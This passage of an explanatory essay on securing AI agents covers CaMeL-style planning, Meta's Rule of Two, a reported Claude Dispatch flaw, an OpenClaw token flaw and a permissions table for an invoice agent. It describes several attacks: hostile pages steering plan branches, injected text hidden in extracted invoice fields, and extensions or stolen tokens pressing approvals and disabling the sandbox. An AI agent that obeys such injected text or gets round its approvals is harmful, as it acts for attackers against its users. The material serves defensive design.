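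Agents that work through the screen are harder to protect this way than AgentDojo's tool-calling agents, because they normally have to look at the screen before choosing the next click, and the screen may contain the attack. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) addresses this by having a trusted model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear. The design kept at most 57 percent of the performance of leading models on OSWorld. It also introduced a new weakness, since a hostile page could show a false button or message that steers the agent into the wrong branch of a valid plan.

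These losses occur on the tasks that most need an agent. Nobody can plan the response to an email before reading it if the email changes the job. A plan with fixed steps, set branches and a few values read from each page is close to the robot's original script, and it brings back fixed rules because they kept that script safe from its input. The differences are that a model writes the plan in seconds for each request, and another model reads the invoice whatever its layout.

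### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies a simpler test to the whole agent. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes input that an attacker could have written.
- **B:** it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside.

If the job needs all three, a person must supervise the agent, or its actions must pass some other reliable check. The reasoning is that stealing data by prompt injection requires hostile text to start the attack, data worth stealing and a way to send it out.

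The invoice agent has all three properties. It reads mail from strangers, has access to the company's accounts and creates bills. The company could divide it into a reader, which has only property A and extracts the four values, and a writer, which has B and C and never sees the PDF. The values still come from a stranger, so a "supplier name" three sentences long could carry the attack to the writer. The code between the two should therefore accept only a name from the supplier list, a short invoice number, a real date and a plausible total. The writer then has almost nothing left to decide, so a script could do its work.

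When the rule appeared, Willison objected that A and C are dangerous together even without private data. An agent that reads hostile text and can change things might delete a shared folder that holds nothing secret. Meta then changed its label for such combinations from "safe" to "lower-risk". The rule is also guidance, with no measured success rate. It is most useful before anyone builds the agent, as a quick way to find the jobs that need CaMeL, a login with narrower access, or human involvement.

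### When a weaker program gives the orders

Limits on an agent also have to cover who can command it. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on a computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman (2026) reported in November that a browser extension able to control the Claude website could also use Dispatch. An extension that should have been confined to web pages could therefore run programs on the computer. It could also reach a different computer, such as an employee's work laptop, if someone had signed in there with the same personal account.

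Dispatch treated a logged-in web session as proof that the user had given the order. The approval buttons were on the web page too, so the extension could press them. An approval protects the user only if it appears somewhere the requester can't reach, such as a window on the computer where the command will run. Security researchers call a program in Claude Desktop's position a confused deputy, because it uses its greater authority on behalf of a requester with less.

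Weizman told Anthropic about the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted the report as valid and aimed to retire Dispatch by the end of October, but the retirement was still under way when Weizman published on 4 November. That is a long time to leave such a flaw open, although an attacker first needed a malicious extension in the victim's browser. Weizman argues that two other Claude features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, share the design. Weizman's employer sells security products, but the concern applies to any company's agent that accepts commands from the web.

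OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps, had a related flaw in January 2026. Its control page accepted part of a web link without adequate checks, so a user who opened a hostile link could give an attacker the token used to control the agent. The attacker could then also turn off approval requests and run commands outside the sandbox. OpenClaw's developers released a fix on 30 January and urged users to update.

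Both safeguards were designed to contain a misled model, and neither helped against someone who could change the settings. Nobody should be able to loosen an agent's limits through the channel that gives it tasks. On a company's computers, only an administrator should be able to loosen them, with a login the agent never uses.

### Permissions for the invoice agent

For the small company, most of the limits can sit in the accounting and mail programs, where they apply however the agent reaches them.

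| Resource or action | Permission | Where to enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| "Invoices" mail folder | Read, mark as read, move to "Needs review" | The agent's own mail login |
| Other mail, and sending | None | The agent's own mail login |
| Supplier list | Read only | Role in the accounting program |
| Bills | Read existing bills; create drafts | Role in the accounting program |
| Final entries, payments, bank details, closed months | None | Role in the accounting program |
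| Files | One working folder, with a daily backup kept for 60 days | Separate account on the computer |
| Programs | Mail and accounting; no terminal or general browser | Operating system and agent settings |
| Network | Mail server, accounting program, model provider | Firewall |
| Login | Expires an hour after the run starts | Mail and accounting services, where they support it |
| Approval | A clerk compares each draft with its PDF and makes it final | The clerk's own login |
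| Log | Every action, with screenshots, kept for a year | Storage the agent cannot write to |

This is stricter than the original paragraph, which let the agent save bills of up to 5,000 outright. The change takes 80 minutes of the clerk's time each month. Once the company has compared a few hundred drafts with their PDFs, it could check only a random sample of the smaller ones, as long as paying a bill remains a separate job with a separate login.

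If an accounting program has no role that allows drafts but forbids payments, as some don't, the company shouldn't give the agent a login. If the program has an API, a developer can write a small tool that holds the password and only lets the agent create drafts. Without an API, an RPA robot can type the draft from values the agent supplies, so the agent never operates the accounting program directly.

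The table would stop the false Acme invoice from changing a bank account, but it would not stop a fraudulent bill for goods that nobody ordered. The draft for that bill would match its PDF in every figure, so the clerk's screen should show the purchase order next to the draft.
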